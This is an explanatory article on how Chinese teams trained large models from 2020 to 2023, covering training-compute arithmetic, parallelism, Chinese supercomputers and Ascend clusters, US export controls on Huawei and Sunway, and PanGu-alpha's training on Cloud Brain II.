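# Chinese large-model training on national supercomputers and domestic clusters, 2020 to 2023

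## What training a large model required in 2020, and which computers China had

Between 2020 and 2023, Chinese companies, universities and state-backed laboratories built their first large models, which are neural networks with billions, and in a few cases trillions, of parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns from data). Most teams used clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Some used clusters of Ascend processors, which the Chinese company Huawei designs, and a few researchers used a new supercomputer of the Sunway line, whose processors are also a Chinese design. During this period the United States restricted, in several steps, which chips Chinese buyers could obtain, so China's training capacity came to depend on policy as well as engineering.

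Chinese teams often compared their training runs with that of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that the American company OpenAI announced in May 2020. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. OpenAI published GPT-3's size and the amount of text it processed in training, which makes it a convenient reference for the runs of those years.

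### The training step and its cost

Training repeats a short cycle many thousands of times. *swCaffe* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2019), an account of training neural networks on a Chinese supercomputer, describes the usual form. In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network layer by layer and stores each layer's intermediate results, called activations. A language model outputs a set of probabilities for the next token, and the loss is a single number that measures how far these were from the token that came next. In the backward pass, the computer works from the last layer to the first, using the stored activations to calculate a gradient for every parameter, which is how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The update then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. GPT-3's training processed 3.2 million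 tokens per step and 300 billion in total, which is more than 90,000 steps.

The cost follows from a simple count. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because the computer needs gradients for the activations as well as for the parameters. From this Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a rule of thumb:

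training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

One FLOP is one floating-point operation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, applies the rule to GPT-3's training run: 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens = about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. (The unrounded parameter count, 174.6 billion, gives 3.14 × 10^23.) The paper also gives the total as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, meaning a machine running at 10^15 operations per second would need 3,640 days, or about ten years.

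The rule leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it, which took less than 10% of the total computation in the models examined. It applies to dense models, in which every token uses every parameter. It also gives only the total computation of a run. A team can use the same FLOP to train many parameters on few tokens or few parameters on many, and researchers later changed their minds about the best balance.

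### Splitting a model over many chips

No single chip could hold GPT-3 during training. Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Dive into Big Model Training*, count at least 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the parameter itself, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the parameter, and eight for two running averages that the standard update method maintains. For 175 billion parameters that is 2.8 terabytes, not including activations. The Nvidia GPU with the most memory in early 2021 had 80 gigabytes, so a team would have needed 35 of them just to store this data.

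Training time was the other obstacle. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, estimated that training GPT-3 would take about 288 years on one V100, the Nvidia GPU OpenAI had used. Liu and Jiang give 90 years. The estimates differ mostly because they imply different chip speeds. Dividing GPT-3's 3.15 × 10^23 training operations by 288 years gives about 35 teraflops (35 × 10^12 operations per second), while dividing by 90 years gives 110 teraflops, close to the V100's theoretical peak of about 125. Real runs do not get that near the peak, so the longer estimate is more believable.

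Engineers therefore divide the work among many accelerators, which are chips built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The simplest method is data parallelism, in which every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes different examples. The chips average their gradients before each update so that the copies stay identical. They do this with an all-reduce, a communication step that adds up the chips' values and gives every chip the total. If four chips calculate gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 6 for the same parameter, all four hold the sum, 12, after the all-reduce, and each divides it by four and uses the average, 3, in its update. In the common ring version, each chip sends nearly twice the size of the gradients at every step, however many chips take part. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 16-bit gradients, that is just under 4 gigabytes per chip.

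Data parallelism alone could not have trained GPT-3, since every copy of the model would have needed its own 2.8 terabytes of memory. The batch also has to grow with the number of copies, and Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) note in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* that increasing it beyond some size harms the model. GPT-3's batch contained about 1,560 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so at most about 1,560 copies could have shared it.

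Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer among several chips. Eight chips can share a matrix with 12,288 columns, the width of GPT-3's layers, by taking 1,536 columns each and then combining their partial results in an operation called an all-reduce. The scheme that Narayanan and colleagues use needs two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, or 384 in total for GPT-3's 96 layers. This worked well for models of up to about 20 billion parameters, which fit inside one server, where Nvidia's high-speed links connect the GPUs. Larger models needed several servers, so the all-reduces had to cross slower cables.

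Pipeline parallelism places different layers on different chips. With GPT-3's 96 layers on eight chips, one chip computes layers 1 to 12 and passes the result to the chip with layers 13 to 24, and so on. To keep the chips busy, engineers split each batch into microbatches and feed them in one after another, but some chips still sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains. With p stages and m microbatches, the idle time is (p − 1)/m of the ideal computing time. For eight stages, that is seven eighths with eight microbatches but only about 11% with 64. Narayanan and colleagues reduced it further by giving each chip several short runs of layers instead of one long run, which increased communication proportionally. Pipeline parallelism needs comparatively little communication because each chip sends data only to the next one in line.

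In practice teams combine the methods. Eight chips might split each layer and eight such groups might form a pipeline, so that 64 chips hold one copy of the model and 32 copies occupy 2,048 chips. Narayanan and colleagues ran a model of 1 trillion parameters in this way on 3,072 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs, the successor to the V100. Each GPU sustained 163 teraflops, a utilisation of 52% of its theoretical peak. This was a very good result, and the team included Nvidia staff. Poor combinations of tensor and pipeline parallelism reduced their throughput by up to half on the same hardware.

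Computers store a number in 16, 32 or 64 bits, and mixed precision saves memory and time by using shorter numbers for part of the work. A 16-bit number cannot exceed 65,504 and carries only about three significant digits, so adding 0.0001 to 1 gives exactly 1, and a small update would be lost. Teams therefore run the forward and backward passes mostly in 16 bits but apply the updates to a 32-bit master copy of the parameters. They also multiply the loss by a constant before the backward pass, which keeps tiny gradients from rounding to zero, and then divide the gradients by the same constant.

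In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small gating network picks one or a few of them for each token. A layer with eight experts that uses one per token has eight times the parameters of an ordinary layer but needs about the same arithmetic per token. The six-operations rule applies only to the parameters that a token uses. The parameter counts of several Chinese models, which run into the trillions, are therefore not comparable with those of ordinary models. The experts usually sit on different chips, and tokens reach them through all-to-all, a step in which every chip sends different data to every other. If four chips hold 100 tokens each and the gating network spreads them evenly, each chip sends 25 tokens to each of the other three, and the results come back the same way.

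### Scientific supercomputers and AI clusters

A scientific supercomputer and an AI cluster each connect thousands of servers, called nodes, over a fast network, but designers tune them for different arithmetic and network traffic.

Scientists usually run simulations of weather, flames or materials in 64-bit arithmetic, because the numbers involved vary widely in size and small errors can build up over many steps. The Top500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, is based on Linpack, a program that solves a large system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. In *AIPerf*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2020) objected that Linpack scores reveal little about a machine's value for AI, which mostly needs 32 or 16 bits, and proposed their own benchmark.

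Sunway TaihuLight at Wuxi was China's best-known supercomputer of the late 2010s. Each of its 40,960 processors had a peak of about 3 teraflops in both 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, because the chip had no native 32-bit operations. By contrast, Nvidia's K40m, a GPU from 2013, ran three times faster in 32 bits than in 64. Fang and colleagues had to convert numbers between formats in software, and one TaihuLight processor trained at between 23% and 119% of the K40m's speed, depending on the network. They later trained on 1,024 nodes.

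*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, called TaihuLight and another Chinese machine, Tianhe-2A, unsuitable for training because neither supports 16-bit arithmetic. That is fair for those two computers, but not for TaihuLight's successor, the New Generation Sunway. Each of its processors peaks at 13.8 teraflops in 64 bits and 55.3 in 16 bits, a ratio of four to one, according to *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025), a study that used the machine. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) includes tests on a newer Chinese supercomputer with a much higher ratio, about fourteen to one. Its accelerators reach 32.7 teraflops in 64 bits and 470 in 16 bits.

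The networks differ too. A simulation typically divides space into blocks, gives one block to each node, and exchanges only the edges between adjacent blocks. Designers can save money on long-distance links without slowing such a program much. TaihuLight connected its nodes at high speed within groups of 256, called supernodes, but provided only a quarter of the full bandwidth between groups. On the new Sunway, 256 nodes share 48 links to the rest of the machine, so if all 256 send data out of the group at once, each gets less than a fifth of its normal speed. Pipeline parallelism suits this kind of network quite well because a node can be in the same supernode as the next one in the pipeline, but an all-to-all exchange across the whole machine is close to the worst case.

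### The machines in China

A large training run needs thousands of accelerators on one fast network, and China had few such installations in 2020 and 2021. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, estimated in its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) that the country had 135 exaflops of total computing power in 2020 (one exaflops is 10^18 operations per second), with AI computing making up more than 40%. This total covers chips in data centres all over the country, many of them running finished models for customers, so it doesn't show how much could be used for a single training run.

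Most large Chinese models of this period were trained on imported Nvidia GPUs. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) examined 26 Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022 and found that the V100 and A100 were by far the most popular chips. It lists Nvidia hardware for 16 of the models and gives no chip or no manufacturer for seven. The other three ran entirely on Chinese processors. The users of Nvidia GPUs were companies such as the search firm Baidu and the e-commerce group Alibaba, along with universities and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute backed by the science ministry and the Beijing city government. Most of their training runs were small, using between 64 and 512 GPUs. The largest single GPU cluster in this account was Fire-Flyer 2, which had about 10,000 A100s. High-Flyer, the investment firm from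 which DeepSeek later emerged, built it in 2021.

Huawei's Ascend 910 was the main domestic alternative. Huawei released it in 2019, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made it on its 7-nanometre process, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET considers Ascend chips probably the most widely deployed Chinese AI chips. The biggest early Ascend cluster was Cloud Brain II at Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which the provincial-level authorities founded in 2018. The cluster began trial operation in October 2020, according to Shenzhen Government Online. *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*, a set of slides by the laboratory's Gao Wen that runs to mid-2021, lists 4,096 Ascend 910s, each with a 16-bit peak of 256 teraflops, twice that of a V100. The laboratory's engineers also rebuilt the network so that bandwidth no longer halved between groups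 of servers, as heavy all-reduce traffic requires. In an industry speed test in June 2021, 1,024 Ascends trained a standard image-recognition network in 0.65 minutes, compared with 0.58 minutes for the same number of A100s.

The remaining group was the national supercomputing centres. China opened six of them from 2009 onwards, in Tianjin, Shenzhen, Jinan, Changsha, Guangzhou and Wuxi, according to *Supercomputing centers unveil new engine for innovation in China* (2019), by the state news agency Xinhua. A seventh, at Zhengzhou, was due to be finished in 2020, according to Xinhua's *China to Build New National Supercomputing Center* (2019). Not all of their machines used Chinese processors. Tianhe-2 at Guangzhou, designed by the National University of Defense Technology, originally ran on Intel processors, as *Conceptual and Technical Challenges for High Performance Computing* (2020) records.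 Tianhe-2A is its upgraded version. The Sunway machines at Wuxi used domestic processors throughout. Only the new Sunway combined domestic processors with 16-bit arithmetic at a scale that mattered for large models.

The GPT-3 yardstick allows a rough comparison. The last column below divides 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP by each machine's theoretical peak.

| Machine | Processors | Peak per processor | Peak of the whole machine | GPT-3's training at full peak |
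|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway TaihuLight | 40,960 SW26010 | 3.06 teraflops (64-bit; no 16-bit mode) | 0.125 exaflops | 29 days |
| Cloud Brain II | 4,096 Ascend 910 | 256 teraflops (16-bit) | 1.05 exaflops | 3.5 days |
| Fire-Flyer 2 | about 10,000 A100 | about 312 teraflops (16-bit) | 3.1 exaflops | 28 hours |
| New Generation Sunway | 102,400 SW26010-Pro | 55.3 teraflops (16-bit) | 5.7 exaflops | 15 hours |

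By 2021 China had at least three machines that, at their theoretical peak speeds, could have repeated GPT-3's training within a week. Peak figures overstate the practical speed of all of them, and probably of the supercomputers most. Ren and colleagues, several of whom worked at Peng Cheng Laboratory, measured 194.5 petaflops on 4,096 Ascend 910s, which is 19% of the theoretical peak. At that speed, training GPT-3 would take 19 days, compared with 3.5 at peak. Their benchmark trains image-recognition networks, so the result is only a rough guide to the speed of training language models.

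Software accounted for part of the gap. In 2024, An and colleagues still judged that the tools for Ascend and other specialised AI chips lagged behind Nvidia's. Access was also limited because the state machines served many users. Peng Cheng Laboratory, for example, set aside more than 80 petaflops of Cloud Brain II, about a twelfth of the machine, for one national programming contest.

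## 2019 to April 2021: the first US export rules and the Chinese chips they affected

Cloud Brain II and the New Generation Sunway, two of China's large machines by 2021, ran on Chinese-designed processors, while Fire-Flyer 2 ran on Nvidia GPUs. US export rules affected the Chinese processors first. Between May 2019 and April 2021, the United States cut Huawei off from the factory that made the Ascend 910 and restricted sales to the designers of the Sunway chips. Most Chinese companies could still order Nvidia's best GPUs until the second half of 2022.

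### The Entity List

The US restricted exports mainly through the Entity List, on which the Commerce Department names organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from several departments adds names by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. Anyone who wants to send a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by US export regulations must first get a licence from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. For most of the Chinese organisations below, the Bureau refused licences by default.

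| In force from | Target | Bureau's policy on licences |
|---|---|---|
| 18 February 2015 | National University of Defense Technology; supercomputing centres at Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | Case by case |
| 16 May 2019 | Huawei and 68 affiliates, including its chip designer HiSilicon | Presumption of denial |
| 24 June 2019 | Supercomputer maker Sugon; Higon and two related chip companies; Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | Presumption of denial |
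| 19 August 2019 | 46 more Huawei affiliates | Presumption of denial |
| 15 May 2020 | Foreign-made chips of Huawei's own design | Presumption of denial |
| 17 August 2020 | Foreign-made chips of any design that go to Huawei; 38 more affiliates | Presumption of denial, except for some telecoms items below 5G |
| 8 April 2021 | Supercomputing centres at Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou; three chip designers, two of them from the Sunway line | Presumption of denial |

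The 2015 US export restrictions concerned American chips in Chinese computers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the National University of Defense Technology had built the supercomputers Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 with US-made processors and boards, and US officials believed that the machines served "nuclear explosive activities". Tianhe-2 was then the fastest computer in the world and ran on two kinds of Intel chip, according to the Benton Institute's *US Agencies Block Technology Exports for Supercomputer in China*. For Tianhe-2A, the university replaced some of the Intel chips with accelerators of its own design.

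In 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to organisations that designed processors or built computers. Its case against Huawei rested on a 13-count US indictment that included charges of supplying goods and services from the United States to Iran without a licence. The Bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) also covers HiSilicon, the Huawei subsidiary that designed the Ascend processors, because US officials expected Huawei to use its affiliates to evade the restrictions.

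The next listing came five weeks later and concerned supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) named Sugon, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute and the defence university as the three bodies leading China's work on exascale machines, which reach at least one exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic. The Jiangnan institute, which had worked on earlier Sunway processors, belonged to a research institute of the Chinese army's general staff. The Bureau also added an alias to the university's 2015 entry, because the university had kept buying goods under another name and from four unlisted addresses. None of the reasons the Bureau gave in these years concerned training AI models.

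### How the foreign direct product rule stopped the Ascend 910

The 2019 listing did not stop production of the Ascend 910. It applied only to items under US export regulations, and a chip that HiSilicon designed in Shenzhen and TSMC made in Taiwan mostly fell outside them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The Commerce Department Modifies “Direct Product Rule”* explains that the regulations generally did not cover foreign-made goods if less than 25% of their value was controlled American content, unless an earlier, narrower version of the direct product rule applied. The American machines in TSMC's plants did not count towards the 25% because they did not become part of the chip.

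US officials regarded this as evasion. In *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, the US Commerce Department complained that Huawei was still designing chips with American software and ordering them from overseas foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. To stop this, the department extended the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, even if the goods contain nothing American.

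The version for Huawei took effect on 15 May 2020, and its full text is in the Federal Register (2020). For an Ascend 910 it worked like this:

1. HiSilicon, which is on the Entity List, designs the processor.
2. TSMC makes the processor in a plant whose essential equipment includes machines that are direct products of certain US technology or software.
3. TSMC knows that the finished chips will go to Huawei.
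4. These three facts together bring the chips under US regulations, so TSMC needs a licence to deliver them.
5. The Bureau presumes that it will refuse the licence.

The rule also placed any chip layout that HiSilicon drew with American design software under US regulations, even if no factory ever received it.

When one company asked what the rule meant by "essential" equipment, the Bureau answered that any equipment of the specified types counts if a plant uses it at any stage of production, including inspection and testing. To escape the rule, a foundry would therefore have had to replace all of its American machines, along with any foreign machines based on the specified American technology, and no foundry could make 7-nanometre chips without them. The rule applies wherever the plant is, even to transfers within a country, so a factory in Shanghai that used American equipment needed a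 licence to supply Huawei, just as TSMC did.

The May version applied only to chips of Huawei's own design, so Huawei could in principle still buy a similar chip that another company had designed and a foreign foundry had made. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) ended this option on 17 August. It extended the rule to any chip from a plant with the specified equipment, "no matter from whose design", if the chip was to go into a product that Huawei made or ordered, or if Huawei took any part in the transaction. For the Ascend 910, this meant that the licence requirement now covered the high-speed memory in the package, which Huawei bought from outside suppliers, as well as the main processor.

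The Bureau rejected a trade association's proposal to exempt older technology, such as chips from 28-nanometre lines. It agreed to consider licences case by case for telecoms products below 5G, but this exception did not help AI processors. On the same day it listed 38 more Huawei affiliates, including the company's cloud-computing companies in China and abroad, which brought the number of listed Huawei entities to 153.

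TSMC complied at once, although Huawei was its second-largest customer. It stopped taking new Huawei orders in May and told investors in July that it would ship nothing to Huawei after mid-September, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020). The deadline came from a transitional clause that let foundries deliver wafers until 14 September if they had started them before 15 May. The Bureau had asked producers how long they needed and turned down a request for six months. A wafer of 7-nanometre chips takes roughly three months to make, so TSMC had time to finish work in progress.

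### How many Ascend 910s Huawei had

After 14 September 2020, Huawei could not lawfully obtain new Ascend 910s without a US licence. Its customers depended on the processors that TSMC had already delivered, and Huawei did not publish how many there were.

The firmest figure for the number of Ascend 910s delivered is a minimum of 4,096, the number in Cloud Brain II, which began trial operation only weeks after the last deliveries. The total must have been higher because Huawei had also sold Ascends to other customers and offered them through its cloud service, but these sales do not show by how much.

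The evidence that Huawei stockpiled Ascend chips is only indirect. AnandTech's *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments in September* mentions widespread speculation that Huawei had acted ahead of the cutoff, but this concerned the company's chips in general, and the article gives no quantity for the Ascend. In late September 2020 Guo Ping, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that the company had enough chips for its business customers and was still assessing its stock because the last of it had only just arrived. He was speaking of products such as mobile base stations and did not single out AI processors.

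A rough calculation suggests why the range is so wide. The main die of an Ascend 910 measures about 456 square millimetres, so a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 120 of them. If every die worked, 35 wafers would have been enough for all of Cloud Brain II. With many defective dies it might have taken twice as many, still a tiny order for TSMC. An order of 1,000 wafers, also modest for TSMC, would have yielded tens of thousands of processors. Huawei could therefore have built up a large reserve without straining its supplier, but the calculation does not show whether it chose to spend its 7-nanometre capacity on AI processors or on the phone chips that brought in far more money. The safest estimate is that Huawei had several thousand Ascend 910s and possibly many times that.

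The shortage did not affect training immediately, because existing clusters kept running and none of the rules required their owners to switch them off. But a laboratory that wanted a second Cloud Brain II had to draw on a finite stock of chips. Huawei later turned to the Chinese foundry SMIC for newer Ascends.

### The Sunway chips and the listing of April 2021

The Sunway designers came under direct restrictions in April 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) covers the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center, also known as Shenwei Micro, which had designed the SW26010 processor of the TaihuLight supercomputer. It also covers Sunway Microelectronics, also known as Chengdu Shenwei Technology. Shenwei is the Chinese name for Sunway. The third chip company on the list was Phytium of Tianjin, which designs general-purpose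 processors. US officials said that these companies and the four supercomputing centres added with them had bought American goods for work that supported the Chinese military, its modernisation or weapons of mass destruction. With the three centres listed in 2015, seven national supercomputing centres were now on the list. An eighth, at Kunshan, which the Chinese government had approved in 2020, was not.

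The April 2021 listing was weaker than the measures against Huawei because the entries for the Sunway companies, unlike Huawei's, do not refer to the foreign direct product rule. American firms then needed a licence to sell the Sunway companies chips, equipment or design software, but a foreign foundry could still make the companies' processors with American machines unless the chips came under US regulations for some other reason. The United States did not extend a comparable rule to Chinese supercomputing bodies until October 2022.

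The foundry that made the SW26010-Pro, the processor of the New Generation Sunway, is not publicly known; neither the chip's designers nor the Wuxi centre named it. Outside analysts usually assume that SMIC made the chip on its 14-nanometre process, the most advanced in volume production in mainland China when the machine was built. This is a reasonable inference, since a domestic foundry would have suited a project with military connections, but it is not based on evidence about the chip itself. If it is right, the chip's supply was more secure than Huawei's but still exposed to US export controls. The Bureau put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, but the strictest terms applied to equipment that only 10-nanometre and finer processes need, so SMIC could still hope for licences for machines and spare parts for a 14-nanometre line.

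The listing came too late to prevent the construction of the new Sunway, and researchers were running programs on all or most of it in 2021. It did not appear in the Top500 ranking. TaihuLight had entered that ranking in first place in 2016, and the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy's *US Commerce Department Places 7 Chinese Supercomputing Centres/Companies on Entities List* notes that it was the first computer to do so without US technology. The new machine could very probably have taken first place too. A quantum-circuit simulation that won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize, a supercomputing award, ran on 107,520 of its processors. At 13.8 teraflops each, these have a combined 64-bit peak of about 1.48 exaflops. Japan's Fugaku, which led the ranking in 2021, had a measured score of 0.44 exaflops, so the new Sunway needed to reach only about 30% of that peak to beat it.

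Entry to the ranking is voluntary, and the Chinese authorities gave no official reason for staying out. Foreign specialists usually explain it as a way to avoid provoking further US sanctions. The timing fits, since the US added the Wuxi centre to the Entity List two months before the June 2021 ranking, and an entry would have drawn attention to the processor and its suppliers. But the secrecy was only partial, because Chinese scientists published papers in the same period that described the machine's processors and network in detail. Fear of sanctions remains the most plausible explanation, though it is an inference.

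### What Chinese companies could still buy

Under the rules of 2019 to 2021, a Chinese company could buy any number of Nvidia's A100 GPUs unless it was on the Entity List or had military customers or uses. In October 2019 the Bureau added to the list the image-recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii and the speech-recognition firm iFlytek, among others, because of their part in the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Baidu, Alibaba, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and High-Flyer were not on the list.

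TSMC made both the A100 and the Ascend 910 on 7-nanometre processes. From September 2020 it could not send Huawei processors that Huawei had designed, but it could still make A100s for Nvidia, which could sell them to Huawei's competitors in Shenzhen. For a laboratory choosing hardware in 2021, Nvidia had the better software and, for the time being, the more dependable supply. High-Flyer built Fire-Flyer 2 in the year after TSMC's last delivery to Huawei.

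## April 2021: PanGu-alpha on 2,048 Huawei Ascend processors

In April 2021, seven months after TSMC's last deliveries to Huawei, a Chinese team published the details of PanGu-alpha, three Chinese-language models trained on the Ascend 910 processors of Cloud Brain II. The largest had 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3's 175 billion, and the team knew of no larger Chinese language model at the time. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) wrote that they built the models because OpenAI offered only limited access to GPT-3 and because GPT-3 had learned mainly from English text.

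According to Peng Cheng Laboratory's *PanGu-α Introduction*, the laboratory led a joint team with Peking University and two Huawei groups. The Huawei groups were Noah's Ark Lab, its AI research lab, and the developers of MindSpore, the software framework the team used to write and train the models. VentureBeat's *Huawei trained the Chinese-language equivalent of GPT-3* credited the work to Huawei alone.

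### The processor and the cluster

Huawei launched the Ascend 910 and MindSpore together in 2019. The chip gets nearly all its speed from 32 identical DaVinci cores. Each core has a scalar unit for control, a vector unit and a matrix unit, according to Huawei's conference presentation as reported in *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs* (Cutress, 2019). The matrix unit multiplies two 16 × 16 matrices in a single clock cycle. That takes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 multiplications, each with an addition, or 8,192 operations. At about a billion cycles per second, 32 cores reach roughly 262 teraflops, close to the 256 that Huawei advertised for the standard version.

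The vector unit handles operations other than matrix multiplication, such as applying a simple function to each number passed from one layer to the next. It performs only 256 operations per cycle, 1/32 of the matrix unit's rate, according to slides by Huawei's Liao. Huawei put two vector units in each core of the next generation, which leads CSET to suspect that the vector unit sometimes delayed the matrix unit. The other constraint was memory. Huawei's *Atlas AI Computing Solution Data* (2021) lists 32 gigabytes per Ascend 910, as much as the larger version of Nvidia's V100 and less than half the 80 gigabytes on the best A100.

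Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory built Cloud Brain II in stages. They announced a first phase of 100 petaflops in November 2019 (CDRinfo, *Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory Plan to Build 1000 PFLOPS Cloud Brain*, 2019) and installed the full machine in an industrial park in Shenzhen in September 2020. It has 512 servers with eight Ascends each. According to Gao, the engineers replaced the usual two x86 processors in each server, the type that Intel and AMD sell, with four of Huawei's own Kunpeng processors. Huawei therefore designed both the general-purpose processors and the accelerators.

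### The three models

| | 2.6B | 13B | 200B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.6 billion | 13.1 billion | 207.0 billion |
| Layers | 32 | 40 | 64 |
| Width (numbers per token in each layer) | 2,560 | 5,120 | 16,384 |
| Training text | 100 GB | 100 GB | 1 TB |
| Ascend processors | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048, then 1,024 |
| Training steps | 70,000 | 84,000 | 260,000 |

All three are dense models of the same type as GPT-3. Width and number of layers determine almost all of the parameter count. Each layer has four attention matrices, which together hold 4 × width² parameters, and two other matrices that hold 8 × width². The largest model has a width of 16,384 and 64 layers, which gives 12 × 16,384² × 64, or about 206 billion parameters. Most of the remaining parameters are in the table that turns each of the 40,000 vocabulary tokens into a vector.

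The team changed the GPT-3 design in one place. In an ordinary attention layer, every token produces a query, a vector that the layer compares with the earlier tokens to decide how much to draw from each. GPT-3 uses the last layer's output for the latest token to predict the next one. PanGu-alpha adds a "query layer" on top, where the query is a learned vector for the position being predicted and is not computed from the text. To predict the 11th token, the model compares the vector for that position with the outputs of the layer below for the first ten tokens, and builds its prediction from a mixture of those outputs. The comparison scores are p W<sub>q</sub> W<sub>k</sub>ᵀ Hᵀ, where p is the position vector, H holds the outputs of the layer below, and W<sub>q</sub> and W<sub>k</sub> are learned matrices.

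The 2.6B model has 1,024 position vectors of 2,560 numbers each, which together fit in a file of only 10 megabytes. Zeng and colleagues wanted the layer to draw out the expected output more explicitly, but did not compare models with and without it, so its effect on quality is unknown.

### The Chinese corpus

The team knew of only three collections of clean Chinese text larger than 100 gigabytes. The largest was about 300 gigabytes, compared with 570 for GPT-3's training set. So the team gathered nearly 80 terabytes of raw text and reduced it to 1.1 terabytes.

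| Source | Size after filtering |
|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl, 2018 to 2020 | 714.9 GB |
| E-books | 299 GB |
| News, 1992 to 2011 | 35.5 GB |
| 15 public datasets | 27.9 GB |
| Encyclopedias, such as Baidu Baike | 22 GB |

The web pages, which came from the public archive Common Crawl, needed the most work. The team removed pages with fewer than 150 characters or less than 60% Chinese characters, stripped out navigation bars and repeated paragraphs, and converted traditional characters to simplified ones. It then compiled a list of 724 "sensitive words" and dropped every document that contained more than three of them. Zeng and colleagues say the list targeted harmful or sensitive content but do not print it, so it is unclear how far it also covered politics. Next, the team used two small classifiers to remove spam and low-quality pages. Finally, it looked for documents that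 largely repeated one another. The standard method took more than eight hours to process less than 200 megabytes, so the team wrote its own, which processed 500 gigabytes in three and a half hours.

After a round of cleaning, the team trained a 350-million-parameter model on 30 gigabytes of the text and measured how well it predicted a set of high-quality documents. They kept the filter rules and thresholds that gave the best predictions, and also read samples themselves.

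Web pages made up 63% of the 200B model's training mix but only 10% of the mix for the 2.6B and 13B models, which were trained mainly on public datasets, encyclopedias and news. This difference makes the three models harder to compare.

### Fitting the model onto the machine

Storing the 200B model takes around 750 gigabytes, or close to four bytes per parameter. At 32 gigabytes per chip, that takes 24 chips, and training needs several times more memory. Zeng and colleagues combined five techniques to distribute training across the chips.

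Three of them are the standard ones: data parallelism, tensor parallelism (the team's name for it is op-level model parallelism) and pipeline parallelism. The engineers matched each to a level of the network. Links between the chips of one server are the fastest, links between servers in a rack are slower, and links between racks are slower still. Tensor parallelism communicates within every layer, so it stays inside the server, and eight chips share each matrix. Pipeline parallelism runs between the servers of a rack. The 64 layers form 16 stages of four layers, with one server for each stage. A rack therefore holds one complete copy of the model, and data parallelism operates between racks, with 16 copies working on different text:

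16 pipeline stages × 8 tensor slices × 16 data slices = 2,048 processors

Rough arithmetic shows why this order works. When one sequence of 1,024 tokens moves from one stage to the next, it carries 1,024 × 16,384 numbers, or about 34 megabytes in 16-bit form, shared among eight chips. The gradients are much bigger. Each of the 128 chips that hold one copy of the model is responsible for about 1.6 billion parameters, and an all-reduce of 16-bit gradients across 16 copies makes each chip send about 6 gigabytes per step. That takes about half a second over the single 100-gigabit port that Huawei's data sheet gives for each Ascend card. But a chip can send the gradients of finished layers while it computes the next ones, so the traffic on the slowest links can overlap with the backward pass.

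The fourth technique, optimizer parallelism, removes duplicated storage. In plain data parallelism, all 16 copies of the model keep the same high-precision parameters and running averages and calculate the same update. With optimizer parallelism, each copy updates a sixteenth of the parameters and sends the results to the others. If Liu and Jiang's count of 16 bytes per parameter applies here, 207 billion parameters need 3.3 terabytes, or 26 gigabytes on each of 128 chips, which leaves almost no room for activations in the chip's 32 gigabytes of memory. Twelve of the 16 bytes are used for the update, and dividing them among the 16 copies would cut the total to under 8 gigabytes per chip.

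The fifth is rematerialization, in which the chips discard many activations within each layer after the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. The forward pass accounts for a third of the operations, so repeating all of it would add a third to the computing. The team limited the recomputation to the inside of each layer to reduce the extra computing.

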